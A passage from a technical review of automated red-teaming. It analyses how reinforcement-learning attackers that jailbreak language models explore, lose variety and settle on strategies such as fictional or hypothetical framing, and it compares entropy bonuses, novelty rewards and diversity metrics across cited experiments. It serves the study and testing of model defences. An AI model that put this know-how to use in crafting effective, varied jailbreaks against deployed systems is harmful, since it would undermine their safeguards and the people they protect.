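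The range of useful weights can be narrow. Cui and colleagues found that bonus weights of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, 0.005 kept entropy stable, and 0.01 made it rise out of control. Cao, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning*, also saw entropy rise out of control when they added a bonus directly. Jin and colleagues instead increased the weight when entropy was below a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.2, entropy was 0.197. The developer chooses a level like this, so it can't be evidence that the attacker reached the right balance by itself.

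To identify this cause, a tester should record the size of the bonus or penalty alongside the reward. The tester can also copy the attacker partway through the campaign and continue training the copy with a different weight. In the example, lowering β from 0.2 to 0.1 would reduce entropy from 0.68 to 0.23 nats.

Entropy can also stop changing because the learning signal has disappeared. When every attack in a GRPO group receives the same score, Bullwinkel and colleagues set the advantage to zero, so the group adds nothing to the reward part of the update. This happens when the attacker has nearly mastered a target and when it has made no progress. Entropy could level off at a low value in the first case and at a high value in the second.

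The tester also needs to measure the success rate and the share of groups in which all the scores are equal. If the judge gives graded scores, the tester should look at their spread before dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose half the attacks in a group score 0.90 and the other half 0.91. After the division, their advantages are −1 and 1, as large as those in a group where half the attacks fail completely. The attacker may then be learning from noise in the judge. A KL penalty still acts when the scores are equal and can pull the attacker back towards its starting policy.

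A third possibility is that the attacker uses a single strategy but varies its wording. Bullwinkel and colleagues observed stable token entropy in an attacker that almost always used fictional framings. They attribute this to the reward, since GRPO reinforces whichever framing works reliably and gives the attacker no incentive to look for another. Labelling attacks by strategy would reveal the problem, because category entropy would be close to zero even though token entropy was not.

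*RAGEN-2* (2026) describes a related failure in which a model's reasoning stays varied but no longer depends on the task, and calls it template collapse. To detect it, the researchers separate the total entropy into two parts:

H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

Here X is the task and Z is the text. H(Z | X) is the variety of texts for one task, which token entropy reflects. The mutual information, I(X; Z), measures how much the text depends on the task. Suppose an attacker faces four behaviours and uses four templates for each, all equally often. If every behaviour has its own templates, both terms are 1.39 nats. If all the behaviours share the same four templates, H(Z | X) is still 1.39 nats but the mutual information is zero. For an attacker, it makes sense to calculate mutual information from strategy labels, because the text of an attack usually mentions the behaviour and so depends on it trivially.

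Entropy can also level off when its gains and losses cancel out. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much each token's update raises or lowers entropy. In ordinary GRPO training, the losses far outweighed the gains for the first 50 steps. The net change then approached zero as entropy settled near zero.

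Xu and colleagues use these estimates to hold entropy steady. They multiply the updates that raise entropy by 1 + λ and those that lower it by 1 − λ, with

λ = (losses − gains) / (losses + gains)

If the losses are 6 units and the gains are 2, then λ is 0.5, and both become 3. When Bullwinkel and colleagues applied the method to an attacker, the absolute value of λ stayed below about 0.12, so there was little imbalance to correct. The same attacker mostly used fictional framings, which shows that more than one cause can operate at once.

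A tester can recognise cancellation by plotting the gains and losses separately. If both are large, the attacker is still changing. If both are near zero, it has probably stopped learning. Comparing the probabilities at two checkpoints also helps. For example, an attacker could go from using three strategies 70%, 20% and 10% of the time to using them 10%, 20% and 70% of the time. Its strategy entropy would be 0.80 nats at both checkpoints, but the KL divergence between the two distributions would be 1.17 nats.

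Finally, the target may be changing. Bullwinkel and colleagues train the attacker and the target in turns. When the target learns to refuse the attacker's usual strategy, the attacker is still likely to use it, but it now earns a below-average reward. The covariance becomes negative and entropy rises, as in the second row of the covariance example. Entropy falls again when the attacker settles on a new strategy. If the tester averages over several of these cycles, the entropy curve may look level.

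Testers can check for this by sending a fixed set of old attacks to every version of the target. If the success rate of those attacks changes, the target has changed. Testers can also run each version of the attacker against a frozen copy of the target, which separates changes in the attacker from changes in the target.

### Exploration when the aim is one best attack

Even if a tester knows why entropy is level, the attacker may be balancing exploration and exploitation poorly. Testers can check this using regret, a measure from bandit theory, which studies how to choose repeatedly among options with unknown success rates. Regret is the expected number of successes lost by not always choosing the best option.

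Suppose attacks of kinds A, B and C succeed 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, the target doesn't change, and the tester wants as many successes as possible. A good tester then explores less often over time. Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that any method that performs well across all such problems must, in the long run, try each weaker kind about ln(T)/D times in T queries, where D measures how easily that kind's success rate can be told apart from A's. D is 0.184 for B and 0.551 for C. The next table compares this ideal with an attacker that always uses 10% of its queries on B and C, split equally.

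| Total queries | Ideal number of tries of B and C | Successes lost, ideal | Successes lost, constant 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 18 | 40 |
| 10,000 | 67 | 23 | 400 |
| 100,000 | 84 | 29 | 4,000 |

The theorem concerns very long campaigns, so the ideal figures are approximate, especially in the first row. The ideal attacker's losses grow with the logarithm of the number of queries, while losses from constant exploration grow in proportion to the number of queries. With constant exploration, the entropy of the choice among A, B and C is always 0.39 nats. For the ideal attacker, it is about 0.05 nats around query 1,000 and 0.006 around query 10,000. An entropy curve that levels off well above zero would therefore indicate wasted queries.

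The ideal curve becomes nearly flat close to zero, but an attacker that settled on A after a few lucky tries would have much the same curve. The two attackers differ in how often they tried B and C before giving them up, so the tester needs those counts. These figures cover only the choice between kinds of attack. Token entropy also includes variation in wording, which could keep it high in either case.

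*Red-Bandit* aims to find the one best style, and its planner converges on it given enough queries. Song and colleagues use a similar approach for mathematics, adding a bonus of 1/√N for an answer the model has already given N times. The bonus falls from 0.5 when N is 4 to 0.1 when N is 100. They also analyse a case with K possible texts but only m possible outcomes, where m is much smaller than K. If learning about one text also teaches the model about others with the same outcome, regret over T rounds can grow roughly with √(mT log T). Without that assumption, it can be as large as the smaller of T and K. An attacker that explores wordings one by one therefore has a much harder task than one that explores strategies and generalises between wordings.

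Diversity that stays level can also be a sign that the attacker is learning little. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) compares a cautious planner with an aggressive one. The cautious planner's diversity measures stayed stable, while the aggressive planner gradually concentrated on effective areas but still covered many others. The paper describes the aggressive planner's pattern as a clear example of exploration followed by exploitation.

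### Exploration when the aim is many failures

Suppose the tester instead wants a list of different weaknesses. There are 20 kinds of attack, each of which works 10% of the time, and the tester has 200 queries. An attacker that uses one kind for 180 queries and divides the rest among the other 19 will find about 3 working kinds on average. One that tries every kind ten times will average about 13. Both average 20 successful attacks, so their expected success rates are the same.

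An even better method is to drop each kind after its first success and spend the remaining queries on the others. This finds about 18 of the 20 kinds on average. The attacker keeps exploring throughout, but the entropy of its choice falls because fewer kinds remain. With a finite list, entropy should therefore fall even when the aim is to find as many different failures as possible. If nobody knows how many kinds exist, the attacker has reason to keep trying new ones for the whole campaign.

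Continued exploration is also necessary if the target changes. Suppose an update at query 10,000 makes B the best kind of attack. An attacker following the ideal schedule for a fixed target would try B about once in 1,800 queries, so it could take a long time to notice the change. The attacker that uses 5% of its queries on B would try it about once in 20, so the extra exploration that was wasteful before the update would now help it notice sooner.

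The appropriate entropy therefore depends on what the tester wants and on whether the target is fixed. Results from mathematics also give no reason to expect a single correct level. Cui and colleagues found no relationship between the entropy levels they imposed and performance, and left the best value as an open question. Jin and colleagues found that correlations between entropy and average accuracy during training ranged from −0.89 on a coding benchmark to 0.63 on an instruction-following test. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports some runs in which entropy stayed high but accuracy fluctuated without a trend, and others in which low entropy came with useful improvement. It recommends reading entropy together with results on separate test problems.

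### Variety within a batch and novelty over a campaign

A tester who wants many failures must also choose the period over which to measure variety. Song and colleagues distinguish batch exploration, which is variety among the outputs a model produces at one time, from historical exploration, which is novelty compared with everything it has produced so far. An attacker can do well on only one of these.

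Suppose two attackers each send 50 batches of eight attacks. One uses the same eight strategies in every batch. The other sends eight copies of a single attack, but chooses a new strategy for each batch.

| Attacker | Strategies per batch | Strategies after 50 batches | Entropy within a batch (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same eight strategies every time | 8 | 8 | 2.08 |
| One new strategy each time | 1 | 50 | 0 |

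The attacker with zero entropy finds more than six times as many strategies. Token entropy describes the attacker's distribution at one point in training, so it can reflect variety within a batch but not whether the attacker is repeating earlier strategies. The first attacker's entropy would stay level for the whole campaign, even though the attacker tried nothing new after its first batch.

The difference also appeared, less sharply, in Song and colleagues' experiments. They trained one model with a bonus based on the history of its answers and another with a penalty for repeating an answer within a batch. On problems the models had not yet solved, the one with the batch penalty averaged 5.39 distinct answers per eight attempts, compared with 4.86 for the one with the historical bonus. Its token entropy was also higher (0.125 against 0.100), although these averages come from only two runs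 each. But the model with the historical bonus solved more training problems and produced more distinct answers over all of training.

Batch variety matters most when developers plan to use the final attacker to generate training data for the target, because they will draw many prompts from it at once. Historical novelty matters more when they want a list of the target's weaknesses, since a weakness stays on the list even if the attacker never uses it again. For that list, a tester should plot the total number of different successful strategies against the number of queries. If the total stops rising while token entropy stays level, the attacker is still producing varied text but has stopped finding new weaknesses.

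## What recorded runs show as queries accumulate

No published study appears to plot an attacker's token entropy against the number of queries and interpret a late plateau as a good balance between exploration and exploitation. That interpretation is an inference from theory, in which entropy starts high because the attacker tries many things, then falls as the attacker learns what works. If entropy then levels off above zero, the attacker must be repeating its successes while still trying something new. Parts of this reasoning can be tested against records of real attackers.

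A few papers plot an attacker's entropy against training steps rather than queries. The difference is minor, because the number of queries is proportional to the number of steps when an attacker writes the same number of prompts at each one. In ordinary training, Bullwinkel and colleagues saw entropy fall steadily, with no plateau. In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) saw it collapse against a well-defended target while the average reward stayed near zero, and they concluded that exploration had ended too early. They describe exploration as sustained when they added an entropy bonus, but that bonus switches on whenever entropy drops below a level they chose.

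*RvB* (2026) makes a theoretical argument about a different quantity, the entropy of an agent's beliefs about which attacks could work. It associates high entropy with early trial and error, and falling entropy with exploitation, as evidence rules out more options. On this account, belief entropy that has stopped falling means the agent has stopped gaining information, which is nearly the opposite of the balance interpretation. The argument holds only on average, because a surprising result can raise uncertainty. For example, an agent that is 90% sure an attack will fail has a belief entropy of 0.33 nats, which rises to 0.69 nats if new evidence lowers its confidence to 50%.

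### Three runs of 36,864 attacks

Tava provides a much more detailed record, from an experiment designed to reproduce the loss of variety that Bullwinkel and colleagues had reported. The attacker was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and the target was the smaller Phi-4-mini. Each of the three runs lasted 12 rounds. In each round, Tava updated the attacker twice, with 1,536 attacks per update, and then trained the target to refuse attacks that had worked. Each run therefore included 24 attacker updates and 36,864 training attacks.

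The attacker received a reward of 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, with no reward for variety. The KL penalty had a weight of only 0.005. The instructions gave the attacker a behaviour to test but no list of strategies, so it chose its own.

A fault in training can also make an attacker repetitive, as happened in Casper and colleagues' toxic-text experiment. Tava therefore limited how much the attacker could learn from one batch and set rules in advance for stopping a run if too many attacks were invalid, success collapsed or the learning signal was missing. No run triggered these rules, and at most 2.9% of the attacks at any checkpoint were invalid.

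After every update, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 behaviours that were not in its training set. Eight attacks make 28 pairs. Tava calculated the embedding distance for each pair and averaged the distances to get d_b(u), the spread of attacks on behaviour b after update u. Attack Diversity Retention (ADR) compares this spread with that of the untrained attacker:

ADR(u) = Σ d_b(u) / Σ d_b(0)

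The sums run over the behaviours. An ADR of 1 means the attacker has kept all its original spread, and 0.75 means it has lost a quarter. In Run 2, for example, the average distance fell from 0.228 to 0.137, giving an ADR of 0.60.

Because the formula divides one total by another, behaviours with more spread at the start count for more. If the distance for one behaviour falls from 0.30 to 0.15 and the distance for another stays at 0.10, ADR is 0.25/0.40, or 0.63, while the average of the two ratios is 0.75. This weighting did not distort Tava's results much. The median behaviour kept between 58% and 64% of its spread, depending on the run, and spread fell for at least 22 of the 25 behaviours that Tava could compare.

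Tava measured success against a frozen copy of the original target. First-attempt success is the share of the 26 behaviours for which the first of the eight attacks worked.

| Training attacks so far | ADR in Runs 1, 2 and 3 | First-attempt success in Runs 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 4%, 0%, 0% |
| 12,288 | 1.08, 0.84, 0.79 | 42%, 4%, 35% |
| 24,576 | 0.67, 0.77, 0.79 | 92%, 38%, 58% |
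| 36,864 | 0.63, 0.61, 0.63 | 85%, 58%, 77% |

Before training, Tava decided that a run would count as showing reduced diversity only if ADR and its whole 95% confidence interval were below 0.75 and the attacker was still effective. All three runs met this criterion at the last check. None did earlier, although Run 1 missed it by 0.004 at the second check.

### Why a single checkpoint can mislead

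The table omits most of the change in ADR between checks. In Run 1, ADR rose to 1.41 after the first update and stayed above 1 for eight updates. In Run 2, it reached 1.66 after the second update. Only Run 3 started near 1 and then fell. A tester with a budget of 10,000 queries could have concluded from Run 1 that reinforcement learning makes an attacker more varied.

The covariance result of Cui and colleagues may explain the early rise, because the attackers' most successful strategies seem to have been rare at first. Hypothetical framing accounted for none of the untrained attackers' 20 successes but 63% of successes in the last three updates. This explanation is a guess, because Tava did not report how probable each strategy was.

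ADR also reversed direction later. In Run 1, it was 0.66 after update 16, 0.83 after update 18 and 0.64 after update 24. ADR typically changed by about 0.05 from one checkpoint to the next, while the confidence intervals were 0.15 to 0.19 wide, so most of the small movements are indistinguishable from noise. ADR first fell below 0.75 after 10 to 12 updates, but its whole confidence interval was below 0.75 at only 11 of the 72 checkpoints, all after update 15.

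To avoid reading too much into one checkpoint, Tava also looked for the first of three consecutive checkpoints at which the whole interval was below 0.75. This came at updates 22, 22 and 20. With 24 updates, update 22 was the latest possible, so the runs end almost as soon as the loss of diversity becomes clear. They don't show whether ADR would have levelled off, or at what value.

Success rates are noisy too. With 26 behaviours, each one changes the rate by almost four percentage points. The attacker at the end of Run 1 had a first-attempt success rate of 73% in one sample and 85% in another, a difference of three behaviours.

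Over each run, diversity fell as success rose, with rank correlations between −0.84 and −0.91. These correlations don't show that the attacker traded variety for success, because any two quantities that drift steadily during training will be correlated, whether or not one affects the other. ADR was just as strongly correlated with the update number, at −0.89 to −0.90.

### Strategy shares that stay level

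Tava's results on strategies bear most directly on the question about plateaus. A program compared each successful training attack with short descriptions of seven strategy families, such as role play or hypothetical framing, and labeled it with the closest match. Tava then calculated the category entropy of the label shares and divided it by ln 8, for the seven families plus "other". A 0 means all the successes have the same label, and a 1 means they are spread equally over all eight.

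| Run | Category entropy (0 to 1) | Effective number of families | ADR at the final check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, first 20 updates | 0.47–0.74 | 2.7–4.7 | |
| 1, last 4 updates | 0.29–0.38 | 1.8–2.2 | 0.63 |
| 2, all updates | 0.47–0.65 | 2.7–3.9 | 0.61 |
| 3, all updates | 0.60–0.71 | 3.5–4.4 | 0.63 |

In Runs 2 and 3, category entropy (the entropy of the strategy shares) stayed within a band throughout the campaign, while the spread of attacks on the same behaviour fell by almost 40%. A tester who tracked only category entropy would have missed most of this decline.

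One possible explanation is that the attacker came to favour a different strategy for each behaviour. Category entropy pools attacks on all behaviours, whereas ADR compares only attacks on the same behaviour. Suppose an attacker first uses four strategies equally often against each of four behaviours, then later uses a different single strategy for each. The pooled category entropy is 1.39 nats at both times, but the entropy within each behaviour falls from 1.39 to zero. Another possible explanation is that attacks within each family became more alike in wording or detail. Tava's published figures do not distinguish between these explanations.

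Entropy also stayed within a level band in Run 2 while the attack strategy changed. After the first update, 70% of successes used format transformation, which asks for the content in another form, and 11% used hypothetical framing. After the last update, the shares were 25% and 63%. Grouping the remaining families together, the entropy of these shares went from 0.81 to 0.89 nats, although the two leading families had changed places.

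In Run 1, category entropy ranged from 0.47 to 0.74 over the first 20 updates (30,720 attacks), then dropped to between 0.29 and 0.38. By the end, hypothetical framing accounted for 79% of the successes, and no other family accounted for more than 9%. Run 3 used the same training method and had almost the same ADR, but it ended with four families that each accounted for between 17% and 32% of the successes. How much spread an attacker has lost is therefore a poor guide to how many strategies it still uses.

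These shares cover only successful attacks, which makes them a weak measure of exploration. Over the last three updates of all three runs, 5,616 of 13,824 attacks succeeded, and the 8,208 failures have no strategy labels. If an attacker divides its queries equally between two strategies, one that works 80% of the time and one that works 2% of the time, the entropy of its attempts is 0.69 nats, the maximum for two strategies. But 98% of its successes come from the first strategy, so the entropy of its successes is only 0.11 nats. Obfuscation made up 0.1% of the late successes in Tava's runs. The attackers may have stopped trying it, or kept trying it and failed.

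The early figures also come from small samples, with 40 to 82 successes in each of a run's first three updates, compared with several hundred per update later. Entropy calculated from 40 labelled attacks tends to be too low, by up to about 0.04 on Tava's scale, but the error is negligible with several hundred. Category entropy may therefore have fallen slightly more than the figures show.

No person checked the labels, and an attack that combined several techniques received only one label. The program also used the same embedding model as ADR, so that model's errors could affect both measures.

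### Message length and other limits

Part of the fall in ADR may come from longer messages. Even before training, pairs of long attacks had more similar embeddings than pairs of short ones. Pairs in the shortest third had an average embedding distance between 0.239 and 0.261, while those in the longest third averaged only between 0.196 and 0.208. By the last update, average attack length was 1.89 times its starting value in Run 1, 1.16 times in Run 2 and 2.07 times in Run 3.

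Tava therefore added a length-matched version of ADR, which was not in the original plan. It sorts pairs into three bands by average length (under 184 characters, 184 to 244, and longer). It then compares trained and untrained attackers within each band and combines the results, weighting each band by the untrained attacker's share of pairs in it. A band counts only if both attackers have at least 15 pairs in it.

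| Training attacks so far | ADR in Runs 1, 2 and 3 | Length-matched ADR in Runs 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 12,288 | 1.08, 0.84, 0.79 | 1.29, 0.86, 0.99 |
| 24,576 | 0.67, 0.77, 0.79 | 0.76, 0.89, 0.99 |
| 36,864 | 0.63, 0.61, 0.63 | 0.71, 0.68, 0.72 |

At the end, the loss was about 30% by the length-matched measure and almost 40% by the ordinary one. The two measures differ even more on when the loss occurred. Run 3 had lost a fifth of its spread after 12,288 attacks by the ordinary measure, but almost nothing after 24,576 by the length-matched measure, which places nearly all the loss in the last third of the campaign.

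The matching is imperfect because the longest band has no upper limit. From update 11 onwards, at least 92% of the trained attacker's pairs in Runs 1 and 3 fell into that band, so attacks of quite different lengths could still be compared. The confidence intervals for the final length-matched values all extend above 0.75, so no run would have met Tava's criterion by this measure. However, they all lie below 1, which is still evidence of some loss. Run 2 is the clearest evidence that length isn't the whole explanation, since its messages grew by only 16% but its ADR fell as far as in the other runs.

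The decision to stop could also make the final values look too low. Tava ended training partly because of the budget, but only after seeing that all three intervals were below 0.75 at update 22. When a curve moves up and down, stopping at a low point exaggerates the fall. If Run 1 had stopped at update 16, its ADR would have been 0.66, and nobody would have seen the recovery to 0.83. The final checks used newly sampled attacks, but these came from the same attackers, and 47% to 74% of the texts were the same as at the previous checkpoint.

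All three runs trained the target alongside the attacker and used the same adjustments to keep training stable, so the results can't show whether either choice contributed to the narrowing. A run against a fixed target would test whether training the target contributed.

Tava also did not report token entropy, which might have fallen along with ADR or stayed level like category entropy in Runs 2 and 3. The training method already uses the attacker's token probabilities, so recording token entropy in a similar experiment would take little extra work. It would give testers the first direct comparison of the curves over one campaign.

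### Attackers that search or use a memory

In *AUTO-RT*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained one model to propose strategies and used a second model with fixed weights to apply them to particular requests. They sampled up to 9,000 strategies and plotted the success rates of each successive thousand. Their method had higher success rates and more variation between strategies at each stage than ordinary reinforcement learning. They interpret the greater variation as a sign that the attacker kept exploring more broadly.

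Success rates can vary a lot or a little regardless of how different the strategies are, however. Eight different strategies that each work 30% of the time show no variation, while two wordings of one strategy that work 10% and 50% of the time show a lot. An attacker whose strategies nearly all fail will also show little variation, however different they are. A separate comparison gives the interpretation some support, since strategies from the new method were less similar in meaning than those from ordinary reinforcement learning for 13 of 16 targets, and more similar for two. But that comparison gives one figure per target for the finished set of strategies, so it can't show whether variety persisted as samples accumulated.

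The closest published counterpart to the balance interpretation comes from work on image generators. *Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Models via In-Context Experience Replay and Semantic-Preserving Prompt Rewriting* (2024) presents ICER, a method that draws on a database of earlier examples to write new prompts. The researchers measured the similarity between new prompts and the database after 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 iterations. They report that ICER's output remained stable instead of degenerating, and conclude that the method balances learned attack patterns against diversity.

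Similarity to a database shows whether an attacker is copying stored examples, but not whether the new prompts differ from each other. An attacker could repeat one new prompt, unlike anything in the database, for 2,000 iterations. If the database did not change, the similarity score would stay level and fairly low. Measurements 500 iterations apart could also miss a temporary collapse or recovery of the kind that Tava saw within two updates. The researchers also check how widely the prompts are spread overall and count the distinct strategies, and they consider the count easier to interpret than embedding similarity.

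*AutoRedTeamer* (2025) keeps a memory of which combinations of attacks have worked and uses it to guide later choices. A second agent looks for new attacks to add to the collection. As with other planners, a tester can track the choice of attacks directly and can include failed attempts in the counts, which Tava's strategy shares leave out.

A flat entropy curve is harder to interpret when the collection of attack types is growing. Suppose the system begins with four types and uses them equally, giving an entropy of 1.39 nats. The second agent then adds four more types. If the entropy is still 1.39, the system is using the equivalent of four types out of eight and may never have tried the new ones. Equal use of all eight would give 2.08 nats. A tester would need to report the size of the collection alongside the entropy to show the change.

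### What observation alone cannot settle

Even a complete record of one run would leave the cause of a plateau uncertain. Tava's data make a lack of learning signal an unlikely cause of the flat category entropy in Runs 2 and 3, because the share of groups that gave the attacker a signal rose from 39% to 89% during training. The data do not separate the effect of a changing target from the effect of changes in the attacker's own preferences, because the two models always trained together.

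A record also can't show what the attacker would have found with more exploration. Suppose an attacker's discoveries plateau at 12 kinds of weakness. If the target has only 12, more exploration would be wasted, but if it has 40, the attacker explored far too little. Its entropy could be identical in both cases. To find out whether more exploration would help, a tester would have to copy the attacker at the start of the plateau, make one copy explore more, give both copies the same number of further queries, and compare the weaknesses they find.

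Changing the target can also reveal differences between attack methods with similar success rates. Liu and colleagues defended each target against the strategies from a first round of attacks and then attacked it again. Against Gemma 2 9B, the best strategies from ordinary reinforcement learning and from their own method each succeeded about 45% of the time in the first round. In the second round, ordinary reinforcement learning succeeded 30% of the time and their method 48%.

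## Whether keeping entropy up keeps attacks different

If falling token entropy makes attackers repetitive, keeping it from falling should keep their attacks varied. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this by training three attackers that differed only in how training controlled entropy. Each started as a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and trained for 200 steps against GPT-4.1. One had no entropy control, one had an entropy bonus, and one used on-policy entropy-flow optimization (OPEFO), the balancing method of Xu and colleagues. Each attacker then wrote eight attacks at a temperature of 1.0 for every behaviour in a test set.

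### How each control changes the entropy curve

The entropy bonus in this experiment applies only when average token entropy is below a cap of 2.0 nats, and it is stronger when the attacker is doing badly. It covers only the first five tokens of each attack, on the assumption that the opening determines the strategy.

Bullwinkel and colleagues report that entropy fell steadily during training when nothing controlled it. A moderate entropy bonus kept it up. When they raised the bonus's maximum weight by half, entropy exploded and the attacks became incoherent. Random text has the highest entropy, so a strong enough bonus can outweigh the reward for attacks that work. The entropy cap gives limited protection because exceeding it only switches the bonus off. Only the reward and the KL penalty can then bring entropy down, and the reward gives little guidance once every attack is incoherent and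 fails.

Xu and colleagues also saw entropy grow out of control in mathematics training, after about 400 steps with a fixed bonus. The attackers trained for half as long, so nobody knows whether entropy would have stayed stable under the moderate bonus in a longer run.

Balancing rescales the updates that raise entropy and those that lower it so that they cancel. It has no target, so it holds entropy near its current level. The balanced attacker's entropy stayed between 0.89 and 1.17 nats.

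### What the three attackers wrote

| Measure | No control | Entropy bonus | Balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final token entropy (nats) | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Effective choices per token | 2.8 | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| Success rate | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Self-BLEU (lower means more varied wording) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Embedding diversity (higher means more varied meaning) | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

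The bonus increased the effective number of choices per token by 79%, but embedding diversity rose by only 13% and the success rate fell by more than ten points. Balancing had little effect on any measure in the table.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also read samples of the attacks. The attacker without entropy control and the balanced attacker both almost always used a fictional framing and varied only the phrasing. The balanced attacker's entropy was level and well above zero, and its success rate was 84%. These results count as healthy under the balance interpretation, even though one framing dominated the attacks. The attacker with the bonus used a wider range of fictional and professional framings, but Bullwinkel and colleagues consider these variations superficial because every attack still placed the request inside a harmless-looking scenario.

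### Why extra entropy can go into wording

Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that the reward causes the range of attacks to narrow. If so, an entropy control doesn't address the cause, because it changes how random the tokens are but not which strategies get high reward.

An attacker can raise its entropy without using more strategies. Suppose a fictional framing works 90% of the time and the next-best strategy works 60% of the time. An attacker that uses only the fictional framing could add 0.69 nats of sequence entropy by splitting its attacks equally between the two strategies, but its success rate would drop to 75%. It could also add 0.69 nats by doubling the number of equally likely wordings of the fictional framing. If the new wordings work as well, its success rate would stay at 90%. An entropy bonus would reward both changes equally, so training would favour the new wordings.

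Entropy probably did not limit the attackers' choice of strategy either. A 100-token attack that averages 1.02 nats per token has 102 nats of sequence entropy. An even choice among 397 strategies, the number in the detailed list that *CoFiBreak* uses for evaluation, needs only about 6 nats. Even if the 1.02 average applied only to the first five tokens, they would have 5.1 nats, enough for an even choice among about 160 openings. The attacker without entropy control therefore had enough randomness for many strategies, but it went into something other than strategy.

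### Weaknesses in the comparison

The judgement about strategies is based on reading samples by hand. Bullwinkel and colleagues print the openings of four attacks per attacker for each of three behaviours, but don't count the strategies. Whether the bonus helped therefore depends on what a reader counts as a separate strategy. For example, an attacker that uses a fictional framing half the time and a professional framing the other half has a category entropy of 0.69 nats if the two framings count as separate strategies, and zero if they count as one.

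Even the small rise in embedding diversity from 0.30 to 0.34 could reflect a real, though partial, change in strategy. *CoFiBreak* compared pairs of attacks on the same behaviour and found that using different strategies instead of the same one increased the average embedding distance by only 0.07 to 0.13, depending on the embedding model and the list of strategies. Most of the similarity came from the shared behaviour. The rise could also be due to chance, since the comparison has only one attacker per setting. Tava's three runs used the same training method and still ended with very different strategy shares.

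A more serious problem is that the attacker without any control may have lost little or no entropy. All three attackers started from the same model, and the balanced attacker's entropy stayed between 0.89 and 1.17 nats throughout, so the shared starting value must lie in that range. The attacker without control finished at 1.02. If all these figures measure the same thing, its entropy fell by at most 0.15 nats and may have risen, which is hard to reconcile with a steady collapse.

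The small balancing coefficient λ also suggests, but only weakly, that entropy would have stayed up without balancing. At λ's highest absolute value, about 0.12, the updates that lower entropy outweigh those that raise it by only 27%. But λ measures relative imbalance, and a small imbalance can add up over many steps. If each step brought losses of 0.05 nats and gains of 0.04, λ would be 0.11 and entropy would fall by 2 nats over 200 steps. In the mathematics experiments of Xu and colleagues, λ averaged only about 0.001 during balanced training, yet entropy collapsed without balancing.

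The curve and the table may describe different text. The bonus applies to the first five tokens. If the entropy curves cover only those tokens, entropy could have collapsed there while the average over the whole message hardly changed. The figure for the attacker with the bonus is unclear in the same way. Over a 100-token attack, the difference between 1.02 and 1.60 nats per token adds up to 58 nats, which is close to the most five tokens could contribute if every token in a vocabulary of 150,000 were equally likely. Either the figure covers only the opening, or the bonus also made the rest of the message more random. Plotting entropy separately for the opening and the rest would resolve this.

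If there was little collapse to prevent, the balanced attacker is good evidence that entropy can stay level while the range of strategies is narrow, but much weaker evidence about whether preventing a real collapse would preserve variety. Only the bonus changed entropy substantially, and it added some variety but made attacks less successful.

The experiment also left the reward for success unchanged, so it can't confirm that this reward caused the narrowing. The attackers' instructions are another possible cause, because they described an attack strategy and part of the reward was for following it. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that training with several different instructions might increase variety, but they did not try it. The instructions are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Tava's attackers also narrowed, and their instructions named no strategies. Experiments that change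 the reward for success are a better test of whether it causes narrowing.

### Rewards for novelty

The idea that randomness alone does not keep attacks different predates GRPO attackers. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, trained a small GPT-2 attacker by PPO, adding an entropy bonus with a weight of 0.01 and two novelty rewards to the usual reward. The novelty rewards were higher for prompts that differed in wording and in meaning from everything the attacker had written earlier in training.

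One argument is that high entropy does not guarantee wider coverage, because an attacker can choose at random among a small set of very different prompts. An entropy bonus does not reward the attacker for leaving that set, since the bonus depends only on current probabilities. A novelty reward shrinks with every repetition because it depends on the record of past prompts.

Their results fit this argument. In an experiment with about 100,000 prompts per run, the bonus alone slightly increased embedding diversity and the share of toxic responses but did not affect diversity of wording. The novelty rewards increased diversity, and combining both of them with the bonus increased it most. Bonus weights below 1.0 all gave similar results, while a weight of 1.0 considerably reduced the share of toxic responses. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 2.0 also increased diversity, but less than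 the novelty rewards did at 0.7.

This evidence is somewhat circular, because Hong and colleagues measured diversity with Self-BLEU and embedding distance, the same two quantities their novelty rewards used. Rewarding a measure usually improves the score on it. But a reward for new wording alone also increased embedding diversity, so the rewards had some effect beyond the measures they targeted. These results don't show whether a person would see different kinds of attack.

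### Overall difference and difference in style

Later the same year, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) looked into this in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*. They gave the attacker a varied list of goals, with an automatic check for each. The attacker then made several attempts in a row, and they rewarded each attempt for differing from the earlier ones.

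They compared two definitions of difference. Overall difference was the ordinary distance between embeddings. For difference in style, they first removed the part of each embedding that reflected the goal, so that attacks with the same approach but different goals would count as similar. They trained three attackers for each method that used reinforcement learning. The table gives the averages for attacks meant to draw unsafe content from GPT-4 Turbo.

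| Training method | Overall diversity | Style diversity | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack training, one example in the instructions | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
| Reward for success only | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% |
| Novelty rewards of Hong and colleagues | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% |
| Varied goals with a check for each | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% |
| The same, plus a reward for overall difference | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% |
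| The same, plus a reward for difference in style | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

The style reward gave the highest style diversity of any trained attacker. The reward for overall difference gave the highest overall diversity, but only by 0.01, well within the variation between runs. In a separate experiment on prompt injection, the style reward again produced more style diversity (0.62 against 0.50), while overall diversity was 0.20 under both rewards. A tester using only the overall measure would have missed this difference in style.

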